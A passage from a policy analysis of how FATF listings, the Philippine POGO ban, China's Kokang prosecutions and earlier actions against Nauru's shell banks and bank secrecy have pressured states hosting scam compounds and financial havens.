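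In the round that covered Cambodia, a country could be referred to FATF's review group for falling short on 20 or more Recommendations, for a rating of "low" on six or more outcomes, or because a FATF member nominated it over a specific laundering risk. The country normally had a year to fix the worst problems before a listing. The review group then negotiated an action plan with its government and made a recommendation to the plenary, the meeting of all members, which decides whether to list the country. The plenary meets every February, June and October and works by consensus, so a few determined members can block a listing.

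A government on the grey list has promised to carry out its action plan by set dates. FATF (2026) doesn't ask other countries to apply enhanced due diligence to grey-listed countries, and objects to banks cutting off whole classes of customers. Some governments have gone further, including Britain, whose rules in February 2026 required these checks on new and existing customers from countries on either list. A bank had to find out more about the customer, the source of the money and the reason for the payment, get a senior manager's approval and watch the account more closely.

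A country that misses its deadlines can move to the black list. FATF then asks every country to apply enhanced due diligence and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. The countermeasures against North Korea include ending correspondent accounts, closing branches of North Korean banks and limiting dealings with North Koreans. Those against Iran also cover cryptocurrency companies.

To leave the grey list, a country has to convince FATF that it has substantially completed its plan. FATF then sends a team to check that the reforms are in use and that the government still supports them. This second step can take only a few months. Bulgaria, Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo passed the first step in June 2026 and were off the list by the end of October.

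### Cambodia met its targets

FATF put Cambodia back on its grey list in February 2019, four years after first removing it. The listing was based on an evaluation from 2016 and 2017, before Sihanoukville's casinos turned to fraud, so the action plan dealt with older problems. Cambodia had to supervise banks, casinos and estate agents more closely, investigate more money laundering, confiscate more assets, give other countries legal help, and adopt financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

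Cambodia's government did much of what FATF asked. In 2020 it passed new laws on money laundering, weapons financing, legal cooperation and commercial gambling. FATF judged the plan substantially complete in October 2022, sent a team to the country, and removed Cambodia from its list in February 2023.

During those four years, the fraud companies moved into the empty casinos. In July 2022 the US State Department lowered Cambodia to the bottom tier of its annual report on human trafficking, partly because of the compounds. The $4 billion in illicit money that FinCEN later identified at Huione dates from August 2021 onwards, so the laundering went on for 18 months while Cambodia was on the list. Prince Bank, which the United States sanctioned in 2025, already had a Cambodian licence when FATF credited the country with better bank supervision.

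FATF could have asked Cambodia for more before delisting it. In 2021 it gave Pakistan a second action plan when the first was nearly complete. But that plan drew on a newer evaluation of Pakistan, and Cambodia had not been evaluated since 2017. The Cambodian government could truthfully say it had done what it promised in 2019.

The listing changed Cambodia's behaviour, but only on the points in FATF's plan. A ruling party gives up little by passing a law if the police leave its friends alone, and prosecutors can bring more money-laundering cases without charging any of the compounds' landlords. In terms of the inequality p × L > R + K, FATF had offered Cambodia's rulers a way to avoid the loss L while keeping the rents R.

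### Myanmar and the moving deadline

Myanmar was on a FATF list from 2011 to 2016, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar faces toughest financial sanctions as progress on money laundering stalls*. It agreed to a new action plan in February 2020, a year before the military coup, and the plan expired in September 2021 with most of it undone. In June 2022 FATF gave the country until October to finish, according to NDTV, and then blacklisted it because the plan was unfinished, not because of the scam compounds.

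FATF now gives scams their own paragraph in *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), the June edition of its black list. It describes fraud in Myanmar as "extensive" and asks the government to deal with the proceeds while taking care of trafficking victims. According to *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, FATF has reinforced this call. But the paragraph on scams comes after the action plan and is not one of its items.

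By June 2026 FATF was urgently asking Myanmar to do two things. The country's financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious payments, had to analyse more of those reports and pass on more of the results. The authorities also had to investigate and prosecute money laundering in line with the country's risks. The second demand could cover the compounds, which are among Myanmar's largest laundering risks. But a lenient assessor could accept a run of drug cases instead, and Myanmar would then leave the list as Cambodia did.

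FATF has threatened countermeasures but keeps moving the deadline. The first two dates in the table come from notices by Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2025, 2026), and the last comes from a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026).

| FATF statement | Countermeasures to be considered if no further progress by |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | February 2026 |
| February 2026 | June 2026 |
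| June 2026 | October 2026 |
| October 2026 | February 2027 |

FATF has technically kept its word, since it promised only to "consider" countermeasures against Myanmar, and only if there was no further progress. In June 2026 it found some progress, including more confiscations and some cross-border laundering investigations. But a government can meet that condition by doing a little before each meeting. Three deadlines have now passed without countermeasures, and Myanmar's generals have good reason to expect none in February.

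Myanmar also has some support inside FATF. Just before the October decision, AsiaOne's *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), a Reuters report, described a Japanese effort to take Myanmar off the list altogether. A Japanese official said this would make business easier and help the economy recover. Another person familiar with the matter said at least one other major Asian country wanted the same. Washington had held its own talks with the military-backed government in September, mainly about closing scam centres. Japan's effort failed for the time being, and Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) confirms that Myanmar remains under enhanced due diligence but not countermeasures.

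The black list has not visibly slowed the compounds' growth. In 2025, the third full year after the listing, construction or expansion took place at two-thirds of the sites that C4ADS examined around Myawaddy. The listing may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how fast the compounds would have grown without it. The main reason to expect little effect is that FATF lists states, so the penalty falls on Myanmar and not on the Karen National Army or the DKBA. Those groups collect their rents on the border however foreign banks treat Myanmar.

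The generals receive part of the money, between $19 million and $96 million a year by the estimates Loughlin cites for the Karen National Army. That seems small compared with what being on a list with Iran and North Korea costs the whole economy. The larger obstacle is K, the cost of a crackdown, because the militia fights on the military's side in a civil war, and a general willing to give up $50 million might not be willing to lose a border garrison.

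### Laos and the Philippines

An action plan can be aimed closer to the compounds, as the one for Laos is. FATF grey-listed Laos in February 2025, and the plan calls for better supervision of casinos and of banks in special economic zones, including "fit and proper" checks, which test whether criminals own or run a business. The Chinese casino operator who runs one of those zones is under US sanctions, so he would be an obvious person to check. By June 2026 FATF had not credited Laos with completing any step, while Nepal, listed at the same meeting, had completed one. The Philippines was on the grey list from June 2021 to February 2025, with a plan that covered the agents who bring high-spending gamblers to casinos. Philippine officials argued that closing the offshore gambling industry, which President Marcos banned in July 2024, would help the country get off the list. The plan did not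 require the ban and the government had other reasons for it, but the listing may have added to them.

### Why banks react

FATF cannot fine anyone, and banks do not have to obey it. The political scientist Julia Morse explains in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that the pressure on listed countries comes mostly from banks and investors, who use FATF's lists as a ready-made rating of the risk of doing business in each country. A listing therefore raises the cost of serving a country's customers even when no government has told banks to act.

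Suppose a London bank earns £400 a year from a small importer of Cambodian rice and £50,000 from a Cambodian conglomerate. Cambodia joins the grey list, and each account now needs a yearly review costing £600. The bank closes the importer's account and keeps the conglomerate's. If the conglomerate belongs to a senator who shelters scam companies, the listing costs him very little and removes a small competitor.

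In an earlier article in *International Organization* (2019), Morse found that countries on FATF's list were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, and that the effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to world markets. This fits Cambodia's record of passing laws while on the list. It also suggests that Myanmar, which has lost much of its foreign business since the coup, would respond less.

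### Measuring the damage

Estimates of a listing's economic effect vary widely. The largest comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and a machine-learning method that chooses which economic variables to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a grey-listing. Their separate estimates of 3.0% for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other flows such as bank loans add up to 9.5%, well above the estimate for the total, which shows how imprecise such figures are.

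FATF doesn't choose countries at random, which is a problem for any study of this kind. A country in political trouble may neglect its financial laws and frighten investors at the same time. Kida and Paetzold can control for growth, debt and similar measures, but not for everything an investor notices.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, compared payments between pairs of countries before and after a listing, using records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The paper found limited evidence of any effect on trade.

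SWIFT data also leave out most of the fraud proceeds, because stablecoin payments don't pass through the network. The 10% fall would therefore be in payments such as an exporter's invoice or a worker's transfer home. A fraud company paid in Tether's USDT would be affected only when it wanted to put money into a bank.

By contrast, *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, 2017) examined cross-border flows for 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found that, on average, a FATF listing had no stigma effect. One possible reason is that a bad reputation repels some money but attracts other money, since launderers may prefer a country with weak rules. The study period also begins before FATF's first blacklist in 2000, and the study combines quite different kinds of list.

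Cambodia's direct investment figures look closer to the null result. Inflows stayed at roughly $3.5 billion a year throughout its time on the list, according to UN Trade and Development. They might have risen without the listing, and some of the money may have come from the same Chinese investors who built the casinos. But an average fall of 3% of GDP would have been nearly $1 billion a year, which should be visible in the figures.

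Even if the IMF estimate is right, a listing would reduce foreign investment and credit by 7.6% of GDP, or about $2.4 billion a year on a GDP of $32 billion. The loss of income would be smaller. But even if it were the full $2.4 billion and the rulers bore a tenth of it, they would lose $240 million, compared with the $600 million they stood to lose by cracking down in the earlier invented example. Even a certain listing would not change their minds, unless they owned a very large share of the businesses that depend on foreign money.

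### The November 2026 report

In July 2026 Britain took over FATF's presidency for two years and made fraud a priority, including, according to FATF (2026), the laundering risks from scam compounds. The first result was a report published on 5 November, *Combating End-to-End Illicit Financial Flows Linked to Scam Compounds*. According to FATF's *Publications* page, it traces how the money is made, moved, laundered and reinvested. In one case investigators followed more than $100 million from victims to a single cluster of wallets tied to one compound, according to *FATF Traces $100M of Scam Victims' Money to One Compound* (Stone, 2026).

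The report also describes scam operations moving from large walled sites to apartments, houses, hotels and rented office floors, sometimes under the name of an outsourcing or marketing firm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026). Some scammers work from moving vehicles. FATF warns that fewer large compounds do not mean fewer criminals or less money. Small sites are not entirely new, though. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a survey for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes scam centres in villas, flats and prisons across four regions, and lists political protection among the factors that help them grow.

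Muncaster lists the report's six principles:

- Pursue the leaders, recruiters, traffickers and other supporters rather than the buildings.
- Disrupt the services that scams rely on, and stop, trace, freeze and recover victims' payments.
- Share information between banks, technology companies, phone companies and the authorities.
- Act quickly across borders, while money can still be frozen.
- Put the protection of trafficked workers and scam victims at the centre of investigations.
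- Keep updating methods as the operations spread out and adapt.

FATF found that countries are generally better at tracing money after a scam than at blocking the adverts, recruitment, websites and phone numbers that come before it. Most of its advice suits governments that want to act, such as Singapore, which already does much of what it recommends. None of the six principles deals with governments that protect scammers, so a Cambodian official could endorse all of them without acting against either of the sanctioned senators.

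The first principle might still change how FATF judges a host state. If the buildings matter less than the people behind them, Cambodia's count of raided locations is weak evidence of progress compared with the number of leaders, landlords and protectors in court. Assessors could apply that test under the existing outcomes on investigation and confiscation.

Another FATF review could cover some host jurisdictions. 品傳媒 reports that FATF decided in October to examine countries with significant cryptocurrency activity and to publish the results in June and October 2027. FATF has not named the countries or explained how it will choose them. Cambodia, where Huione turned stablecoins into cash for years, would be a reasonable candidate if FATF counts unlicensed trade as well as registered exchanges.

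### Whether to list a country for complicity

FATF could go further and list a host state because its officials profit from fraud. AML RightSource argues that reputational pressure does not work when a state earns money from the crime. It wants targeted sanctions on officials and a general withdrawal of banks from host jurisdictions. The company sells compliance services and would gain from such a policy, but Cambodia's record supports its argument about reputational pressure. The Cambodian government passed four laws because of the grey list, yet the compounds kept growing.

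FATF's procedure already allows this, because members can nominate a country for a specific risk even if it has no technical deficiencies. Under rules adopted in October 2024, however, FATF reviews countries that the United Nations classes as least developed only if it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it gives them two years to improve before listing them. Cambodia is one of them. If assessors finished its next full evaluation in 2028, the ordinary route could not put it back on the list before 2030. Members who wanted to act sooner would have to argue that its fraud industry is a significant risk now, which should not be hard with tens of thousands of workers and a $15 billion forfeiture suit as evidence.

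Judging results would be much more practical for FATF than proving complicity. Its assessors are mostly regulators, lawyers and financial investigators. They can count prosecutions but have no way to show that a senator took a bribe, and his government would dispute the accusation. An action plan could require Cambodia to publish the addresses of the compounds it says it has closed, let the visiting team choose which to inspect, and report who ends up owning Prince Group's seized casinos. It could also require cases against the owners of buildings where police found scams, whoever they are. A government that was not complicit could do all this in a year.

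A host state that resists reform could still pass by sacrificing a few people, as Cambodia may have done with Chen Zhi. But that would hurt its rulers more than enacting another law, especially if they had to sacrifice landlords too.

Politics among the members is a more serious objection, because a listing for complicity would accuse a government of crime. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stands, but Russia is on neither list despite Ukraine's repeated requests. China, a member with close ties to Cambodia, could resist a listing of Phnom Penh, though it also wants the scam bosses caught. Japan's campaign for Myanmar shows that a member can put trade first even when the host's compounds are notorious. The grey list does include the British Virgin Islands, where Prince Group's managers kept their holding companies. Members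 can more easily agree to list a small territory for weak company registers than a government for complicity.

A listing for fraud would still hurt the wrong people. FATF asks countries not to disrupt or discourage aid, legitimate charities' work or money that workers send home, and it makes a special plea for earthquake relief in Myanmar. Banks can ignore this without breaking any rule, and they lose little by closing an account that brings in a few hundred pounds. *Broken Relationships*, by Ingo Borchert, Ralph De Haas and colleagues, examines banks in emerging Europe that lost correspondent accounts as foreign banks reacted to tougher rules on financial crime. Firms that used those banks exported less, replaced only part of the lost exports with domestic sales, and cut jobs. Garment factories in Phnom Penh, whose workers have nothing to do with the compounds, would face similar trouble.

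One of FATF's two outstanding demands of Myanmar is that its financial intelligence unit pass more information to the police. The police serve a military-backed government that treats donations to its opponents as terrorist financing, so better tracing of money could help them imprison people for donations such as a shopkeeper's gift to a clinic. FATF says it will watch for undue scrutiny of legitimate payments, but it has no staff in Myanmar to do so.

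Countermeasures would add to this harm and probably achieve little. An economist told Myanmar Now that the measures could block foreign currency transfers and damage imports and trade. The militias on the Thai border would keep collecting rent in baht and stablecoins. North Korea has been under countermeasures since 2011, and FATF says its connections to the international financial system have increased despite them. In 2026 the FBI blamed it for stealing more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

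Cambodia has much more to lose from a listing than Myanmar. Most of its bank deposits are in US dollars, so its banks depend on correspondent accounts abroad, and some of the elite who shelter compounds also own banks, hotels and property companies that need foreign partners. The inequality suggests threatening to list Cambodia before doing so, since a country on the list has already suffered much of the harm. FATF could tell Phnom Penh in 2027 which results it expects and by when. The threat would have to be more believable than the one to Myanmar, with a fixed deadline and required results that Cambodia couldn't meet by showing a little progress at each of FATF's three yearly meetings.

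## Two closures from within the region: the Philippines and Kokang

In two places in Southeast Asia, most of the visible scam industry disappeared within about a year. The Philippine government banned offshore gambling companies, some of which had been fronts for fraud. In Kokang, a small region of Myanmar on the Chinese border, a rebel offensive drove out the families who sheltered the compounds, and China put them on trial.

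### Licences and rents in the Philippines

Many Philippine scam hubs developed under cover of government gambling licences. Under President Rodrigo Duterte (2016 to 2022), the state gambling regulator, PAGCOR, licensed companies called Philippine Offshore Gaming Operators (POGOs). Many had links to China and ran online gambling for customers abroad.

Loughlin describes who earned from the operators. A 2021 law taxed their gross gambling revenue at 5%. Local governments collected fees and rents, and landlords profited from a property boom. An operator needed permits and a "letter of no objection" from the mayor. Local police protected the sites or ignored them. Two economic zones had their own regulators, so a company could choose where to seek a licence.

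The tax applied to gambling revenue, so the treasury earned nothing from a fraud team that worked behind a gambling licence, although the team's landlord still collected rent.

About 300 POGOs held licences at the peak, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Fall of POGOs*. Stricter tax rules and the pandemic then drove many of them underground. Just before the ban, only 42 operators and 18 supporting companies still had licences, a drop of at least four-fifths from the peak.

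### How the ban came about

Starting in 2023, national agencies raided licensed POGOs around Manila and found fraud equipment and trafficked workers. The Presidential Anti-Organized Crime Commission (PAOCC) and military intelligence bypassed the local police, whom they accused of complicity or inaction. In March 2024 a raid on a complex in Bamban, north of Manila, freed more than 800 people.

Senators then questioned Bamban's mayor, Alice Guo. Fingerprints showed that she and a woman named Guo Hua Ping were the same person, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *One year after ban, Pogo's shadow still looms in the Philippines*. *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia’s Special Economic Zones* (Bruno, 2026) cites a BBC report that a court jailed her for life in November 2025. A Philippine Senate committee also reported that, across the wider industry, thousands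 of people were forced into crime behind businesses that looked legitimate.

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr announced the ban in July 2024. Loughlin argues that rival politicians, open hearings and the press turned a scandal into pressure that the government could not wait out. In Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, China and other foreign governments had to supply most of that pressure.

The Philippine authorities had differing interests, although the inequality p × L > R + K assumes a single decision-maker. Mayors, landlords and local police earned much of the money, while the senators who exposed them had little to lose and could win votes. Marcos had inherited the licences from his predecessor, and FATF's grey list may have given him another reason to act. The licensed industry had also shrunk to a fraction of its former size, so a ban meant giving up less in rents. The Senate hearings probably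 explain why the ban came in 2024, and the smaller rents help explain why nobody stopped it.

### How much closed

PAGCOR had cancelled every licence by 1 January 2025. More than 22,000 of the 33,863 registered foreign workers had left the country by then, according to Bombo Radyo's *Over 11,000 Foreign POGO Workers Remain in the Philippines Despite Ban*, and immigration officers were looking for the rest.

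These figures cover only legal operators. In October 2024 PAOCC's chief estimated that about 100 POGOs were still operating (Argosino 2024, *100 Philippine offshore gaming hubs still operating despite ban, authorities vow crackdown*). Only 60 companies had licences before the ban, so some of the 100 must already have been illegal. Jonvic Remulla, the interior secretary, predicted that "guerilla operations will flourish" (DILG release, *Remulla*, 2024).

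Officials have since disagreed about whether he was right. The justice secretary, Fredderick Vida, says that no POGOs remain, legal or illegal, according to Focus Gaming News' *The Philippines says no illegal online offshore gaming operations left*. But in December 2025 the police chief, Jose Melencio Nartatez, said that foreigners were still trying to set up underground, according to Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Foreigners attempting to revive Pogo hubs underground* (2025). A weaker source, AlienWP's *Philippine police crack down on scam hubs that reformed after POGO ban*, reports that Nartatez later confirmed smaller hubs in parts of Manila, Palawan and Cebu.

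Some of the new operators are Filipinos. PAOCC's spokesman called them "veterans" of raided hubs who now run their own scam farms, according to Daily Tribune's *PAOCC uncovers Filipino scams despite POGO closure* (2024). Local staff keep the skills they learned even after their foreign bosses are deported.

Even so, Loughlin judges that the industry is much smaller and less visible than at its peak. A 2025 law made the ban permanent, provided for the seizure of POGO assets and set penalties for officials who help the operators. In April 2026 the agencies agreed on common procedures for raids, evidence and prosecutions, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines adopts rules to lock in POGO ban* (2026). The treatment of victims has lagged behind. UN News (2026) reports that almost two years after the Bamban raid, UNODC was still helping PAOCC write procedures for identifying trafficked workers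 and sending them home.

### Kokang's ruling families

Four families, the Bai, Ming, Wei and Liu, dominated Kokang, according to The Standard's *Five Myanmar linked scammers sentenced to death in Chinese Court*. The local militia, formally part of Myanmar's military, let Chinese-led fraud companies turn the casinos of Laukkaing, Kokang's capital, into scam compounds. Chinese courts found that the Bai and Wei families also set up their own compounds, brought in outside financiers and gave them armed protection. Recruiters lured workers with paid trips to carry jade or luxury watches across the border.

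Many of the workers and victims were Chinese, and the subject became a public concern in China. One of the country's most successful films of 2023 was about a man trafficked into a scam compound.

In October 2023 three armed groups, calling themselves the Three Brotherhood Alliance, attacked the military and its allies in northern Myanmar. One of them, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army, wanted to recover Kokang, which it had lost to a breakaway faction. The alliance presented the offensive as a campaign against fraud, but Loughlin sees it mainly as a war for territory. He notes that an armed group's efforts against scams seem to have influenced whether China supported the group.

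China also pressed Myanmar's generals directly. In November Chinese police issued public warrants for Ming Xuechang, the head of the Ming family, and three relatives. Ming Xuechang killed himself as Myanmar's authorities moved to arrest him, according to Caixin Global's *China executes 11 in Myanmar border scam syndicate crackdown* (2026). The rebels took Laukkaing in early January 2024. Later that month Myanmar handed over several more suspects, including Bai Suocheng, the head of the Bai family.

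While the families held the border for the military, the generals would have lost a lot by giving them up (K in the inequality). By late January the families had no territory left to defend and no rents to share, so the generals lost little by sending them to China. Their handover is therefore weak evidence about whether the generals would give up the Karen National Army's leaders, who still hold their land on the Thai border.

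### The trials

Chinese courts had sentenced more than 41,000 people returned from northern Myanmar by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts conclude trials of two criminal gangs from northern Myanmar* (2026). The figures below for the Ming family come from Rainbow Radio's *China executes 11 members of Myanmar scam mafia* (2026), for the Bai family from Caixin Global's *China executes four more chiefs in Myanmar cyberfraud crackdown* (2026), and for the Wei family from Xinhua's *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (2026).

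| Family | Proceeds | Chinese citizens killed | Death sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming | Over 10 billion yuan, 2015 to 2023 | 14 | 11, all carried out by 29 January 2026 |
| Bai | Over 29 billion yuan | 6 | 5; four carried out by 2 February 2026, and Bai Suocheng died of illness |
| Wei | 12.2 billion yuan, from 2019 | 4 | 3, in first verdicts on 13 October 2026 |

The proceeds include gambling, at least for the Ming and Wei families. When the main Wei trial opened in May 2026, prosecutors put the fraud at just over 2.4 billion yuan (Xi and Cheng, 2026, *诈骗数额超24亿元 缅北果敢魏家犯罪集团主案一审开庭*). That trial covered only some of the defendants, but gambling may well account for most of the 12.2 billion.

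The Ming figures also allow a rough check on the assumed $350 a day per worker. The family had 10,000 people working for it at its peak, according to a Chinese state television report cited by ABC17 News. Even if all of its 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) had come from fraud in the last two years, each worker would have brought in about $190 a day. The court could count only the money that investigators found, so the true figure may be higher, but the gap is still a reason to prefer the lower estimates of the industry's size.

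The trials were fast. A Shenzhen court sentenced the Bai defendants to death in November 2025, a higher court rejected their appeals on 24 December, and the four still alive had been executed by early February. China's top court, which must approve every death sentence, said the men had been allowed to see their families (Cao, 2026, *4 Myanmar syndicate members executed*). The Ming trial was closed to the public. Chinese state media describe the main Wei trial as open and say defence lawyers challenged the evidence, but outsiders cannot easily check how much their challenges influenced the verdict.

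The treatment of ordinary workers is at least as troubling. The Standard reports that the Ming family is thought to have detained at least 10,000 people. If those are the same 10,000 who worked for it, many of the people who carried out its fraud were prisoners. Some of them may be among the 41,000 people the courts sentenced, but the top court's totals do not separate out those who acted under threat.

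### Whether other states could do the same

Cambodia could adopt the same ban as the Philippines, but it lacks the political opposition that made the Philippine ban last. It has no rival senators to question the two senators whom the United States has sanctioned. Foreign governments can publish evidence, as the United States did in its indictment of Chen Zhi, but they can't create an opposition to use it.

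The closure in Kokang depended on advantages that few countries have. China borders the region, trades with everyone in it and has influence over both the generals and the rebels. It also had an ally of convenience that was ready to fight for the land anyway. The United States has none of these advantages on the Thai–Myanmar border. Thailand shares that border and could cut off power and fuel, but it has not removed the militias there.

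Thailand's war with Cambodia is an example of a neighbour using force without a willing local partner. In December 2025 Thai jets struck O'Smach, a Cambodian border town where an estimated 10,000 people worked in compounds. Thai soldiers then found scripts for romance scams, fake police uniforms and lists of victims. An article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs reports the Thai army's claim that scam companies had funded Cambodian forces and lent them buildings for snipers and drones, though Thailand has an obvious interest in making that claim.

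Cambodia accuses Thailand of using the scams as an excuse to take territory. Thai forces stayed in O'Smach after the ceasefire, and tension rose there again in April 2026. Thai officials think the fraud companies are waiting to reclaim their property. The strikes closed a compound for a time but left a border dispute that makes police cooperation harder.

Even where force works, it protects the victims the powerful neighbour cares about. All the deaths listed in the Kokang verdicts were of Chinese citizens. Now that China has imprisoned 41,000 people, fraud companies have good reason to leave Chinese targets alone, but little reason to stop cheating Americans or Germans. Beijing has also avoided criticising Cambodia directly, so it is unlikely to fight the whole industry on everyone's behalf.

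### Where the fraud went

The 41,000 people whom China sentenced are about 14% of the 300,000 whom the UN counts in scam operations. Those still in prison cannot move to another compound, which is an advantage of mass handovers over deportation, though handovers can be unjust to people who were forced to work. The Philippine ban sent people away instead. Even if all 22,000 foreign workers who left had gone straight to compounds elsewhere, they would have added only about 7% to the UN total, and many of them had presumably worked in real gambling.

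Companies and bosses are harder to follow. The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023), published the year before the ban, quotes Jeremy Douglas of UNODC as saying that crackdowns in the Philippines and Cambodia had caused "a partial displacement" to remote borders along the Mekong. Loughlin says Tachileik, in eastern Shan State, has taken in operations from other hubs, but not how many came from Kokang. Cambodia may have gained some as well. The UN put Cambodia's scam workforce at 100,000 in August 2023, two months before the Kokang offensive, and Sims later put it at 150,000, though better counting could also explain the increase.

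The number of telecom and online fraud cases that Chinese courts concluded rose by 48.4% in 2023 and 29.4% in 2024, but by only 1.2% in 2025. China's top court calls this slowdown a sign of success. It may be, but growth would also slow if the courts had finished trying a wave of returned suspects. The 2025 total was still nearly double that of 2022.

Evidence from further away is suggestive at best. Nigerian police arrested nearly 1,000 people in late 2024 and early 2025, most of them from East and Southeast Asia, according to a UNODC report cited in Southlake Sentinel's *UN releases report on global scam operations* (2025). The timing fits the Philippine deadline, but the arrests do not show where the suspects had worked before. INTERPOL (2025) named West Africa as a possible new regional hub. It also found that 74% of trafficking victims in its notices from the previous five years had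 gone to Southeast Asia. If INTERPOL published that share by year, readers could check whether it fell after the Kokang closure and the POGO ban.

Lucente (2026), in the UN research institute survey *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, calls the dominant pattern displacement rather than disruption, and reports Asian-led scam models in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Pacific. But Lucente relies here on Amerhauser and Goodwin, and says their study identifies displacement as a future risk, which is a weaker claim. UNODC's Benedikt Hofmann gives a more careful explanation in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* (2025), attributing the spread partly to ordinary growth and partly to syndicates hedging against future crackdowns. On that account, some of the African sites would exist even if Manila and Beijing had done nothing.

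Bruno sees the Oecusse Digital Trade Zone in Timor-Leste as an early copy of the special economic zones that hosted compounds elsewhere. Timor-Leste has competitive elections, so an inquiry like the Philippine one is possible there. It would be easier to hold now than after local landlords and police come to depend on the rent.

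## Earlier campaigns against tax, banking and ransomware havens

Rebels in Kokang and senators in the Philippines had their own reasons to attack the scam industry. Outside governments rarely have such allies, so they must put pressure on a haven from abroad. Since 2000 they have done this to tax, banking and ransomware havens, with mixed results. Nauru closed its sham banks, and Switzerland and Luxembourg gave up bank secrecy, but Russia still shelters ransomware gangs.

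### Nauru's shell banks

In June 2000 FATF published its first blacklist, formally a list of non-cooperative countries and territories. FATF listed 23 places in all and removed the last, Myanmar, in October 2006.

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, was on the list from the start. It had 400 offshore banks, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Nauru in deep FATF water*. These were shell banks, which held a licence but had no real office or staff. Someone who bought a licence could open an account at a real bank abroad in the shell bank's name and pass other people's money through it. The real bank could see that a payment came from another bank, but not whose money it was. The US Treasury objected to the secrecy, the sale of licences and the lack of supervision, according to FinCEN's *Withdrawal of Notice of the Finding of the Republic of Nauru* (2008).

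In December 2001 FATF announced that its members would apply countermeasures against Nauru, starting with closer monitoring and reporting of payments involving the country. A year later the US Treasury named the whole country a money-laundering concern under Section 311, the power it later used against Huione. In April 2003 the Treasury proposed to bar every financial institution in Nauru from holding correspondent accounts at American banks.

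Nauru's parliament then ended the business. Central Banking's *Nauru passes legislation to axe offshore banks* reports that most licences were to expire in 30 days, including those of Russian-owned banks accused of laundering billions of dollars. Banks with American, Australian, New Zealand or EU owners got six months. FinCEN's *Withdrawal of the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Against the Republic of Nauru* (2008) reports that a 2004 act made the licences expire permanently. Nauru also made money laundering a crime and required reports of suspicious transactions. FATF lifted its countermeasures in October 2004 and took Nauru off the list a year later, more than five years after putting it on. The United States did not withdraw its own finding until April 2008.

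The proposed American ban never took effect. Yet a 2005 warning from the International Chamber of Commerce described dealings with Nauru's banks as already prohibited, which suggests that even specialists treated the proposal as a rule. This fits the political scientist Jason Sharman's explanation of the power of blacklists, based on seven tax havens as well as Austria and Switzerland. Like Morse, he traces that power to investors, and he finds that the prospect of their leaving can be enough to push governments into costly reforms.

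Nauru was unusually exposed to this threat because it sold bank licences, which nobody would buy if banks in New York and Sydney refused to open accounts for the holders. In the inequality p × L > R + K, the threat therefore removed the rents R as well as imposing a loss L. The cost of a crackdown, K, was also small, because the banks employed almost nobody on the island and no militia depended on them.

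Even in these favourable conditions, the closure was incomplete. ICC's warning *Black-listed Nauru banks re-emerging* (2005) reports that several banks had gone quiet and then resumed operating while disguising their origins. After cancelling a bank's licence, Nauru could not stop the former owner from using the bank's name abroad.

Complying did not fully restore Nauru's reputation either. About 15 years after the shell banks appeared, the Australian bank Westpac withdrew from the island. An opposition politician told Shine that Australian banks had not acted so strongly even during the blacklisting. Sharman thought Westpac was reacting to the government then in power, but he also pointed to Nauru's long history of questionable finance. A haven has less reason to reform if it expects banks to hold its past against it.

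### Treaties that moved the money

The campaign against bank secrecy began with a similar threat to governments. In April 2009 the G20, the group of the largest economies, threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to share information about bank accounts. To be in good standing, each haven had to sign at least 12 treaties to share tax information. Within five days all of them had promised to do so, and they signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

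Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured how the treaties affected bank deposits in havens. They used confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country held in banks in each of 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, would cut French deposits in Swiss banks by about 11%. The treaties didn't cover companies, which own perhaps half of such deposits, so the drop among tax evaders was probably about 22%.

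Most of the money that moved went to other havens. Deposits in the havens stayed around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each additional treaty France signed was associated with 1.2% more French money in each haven that had no treaty with France, but no increase in havens that had one. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%. Other differences between the two islands could explain some of that gap, but the 1.2% estimate comes from following the same pairs of countries over time.

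For example, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people was secretly recorded discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

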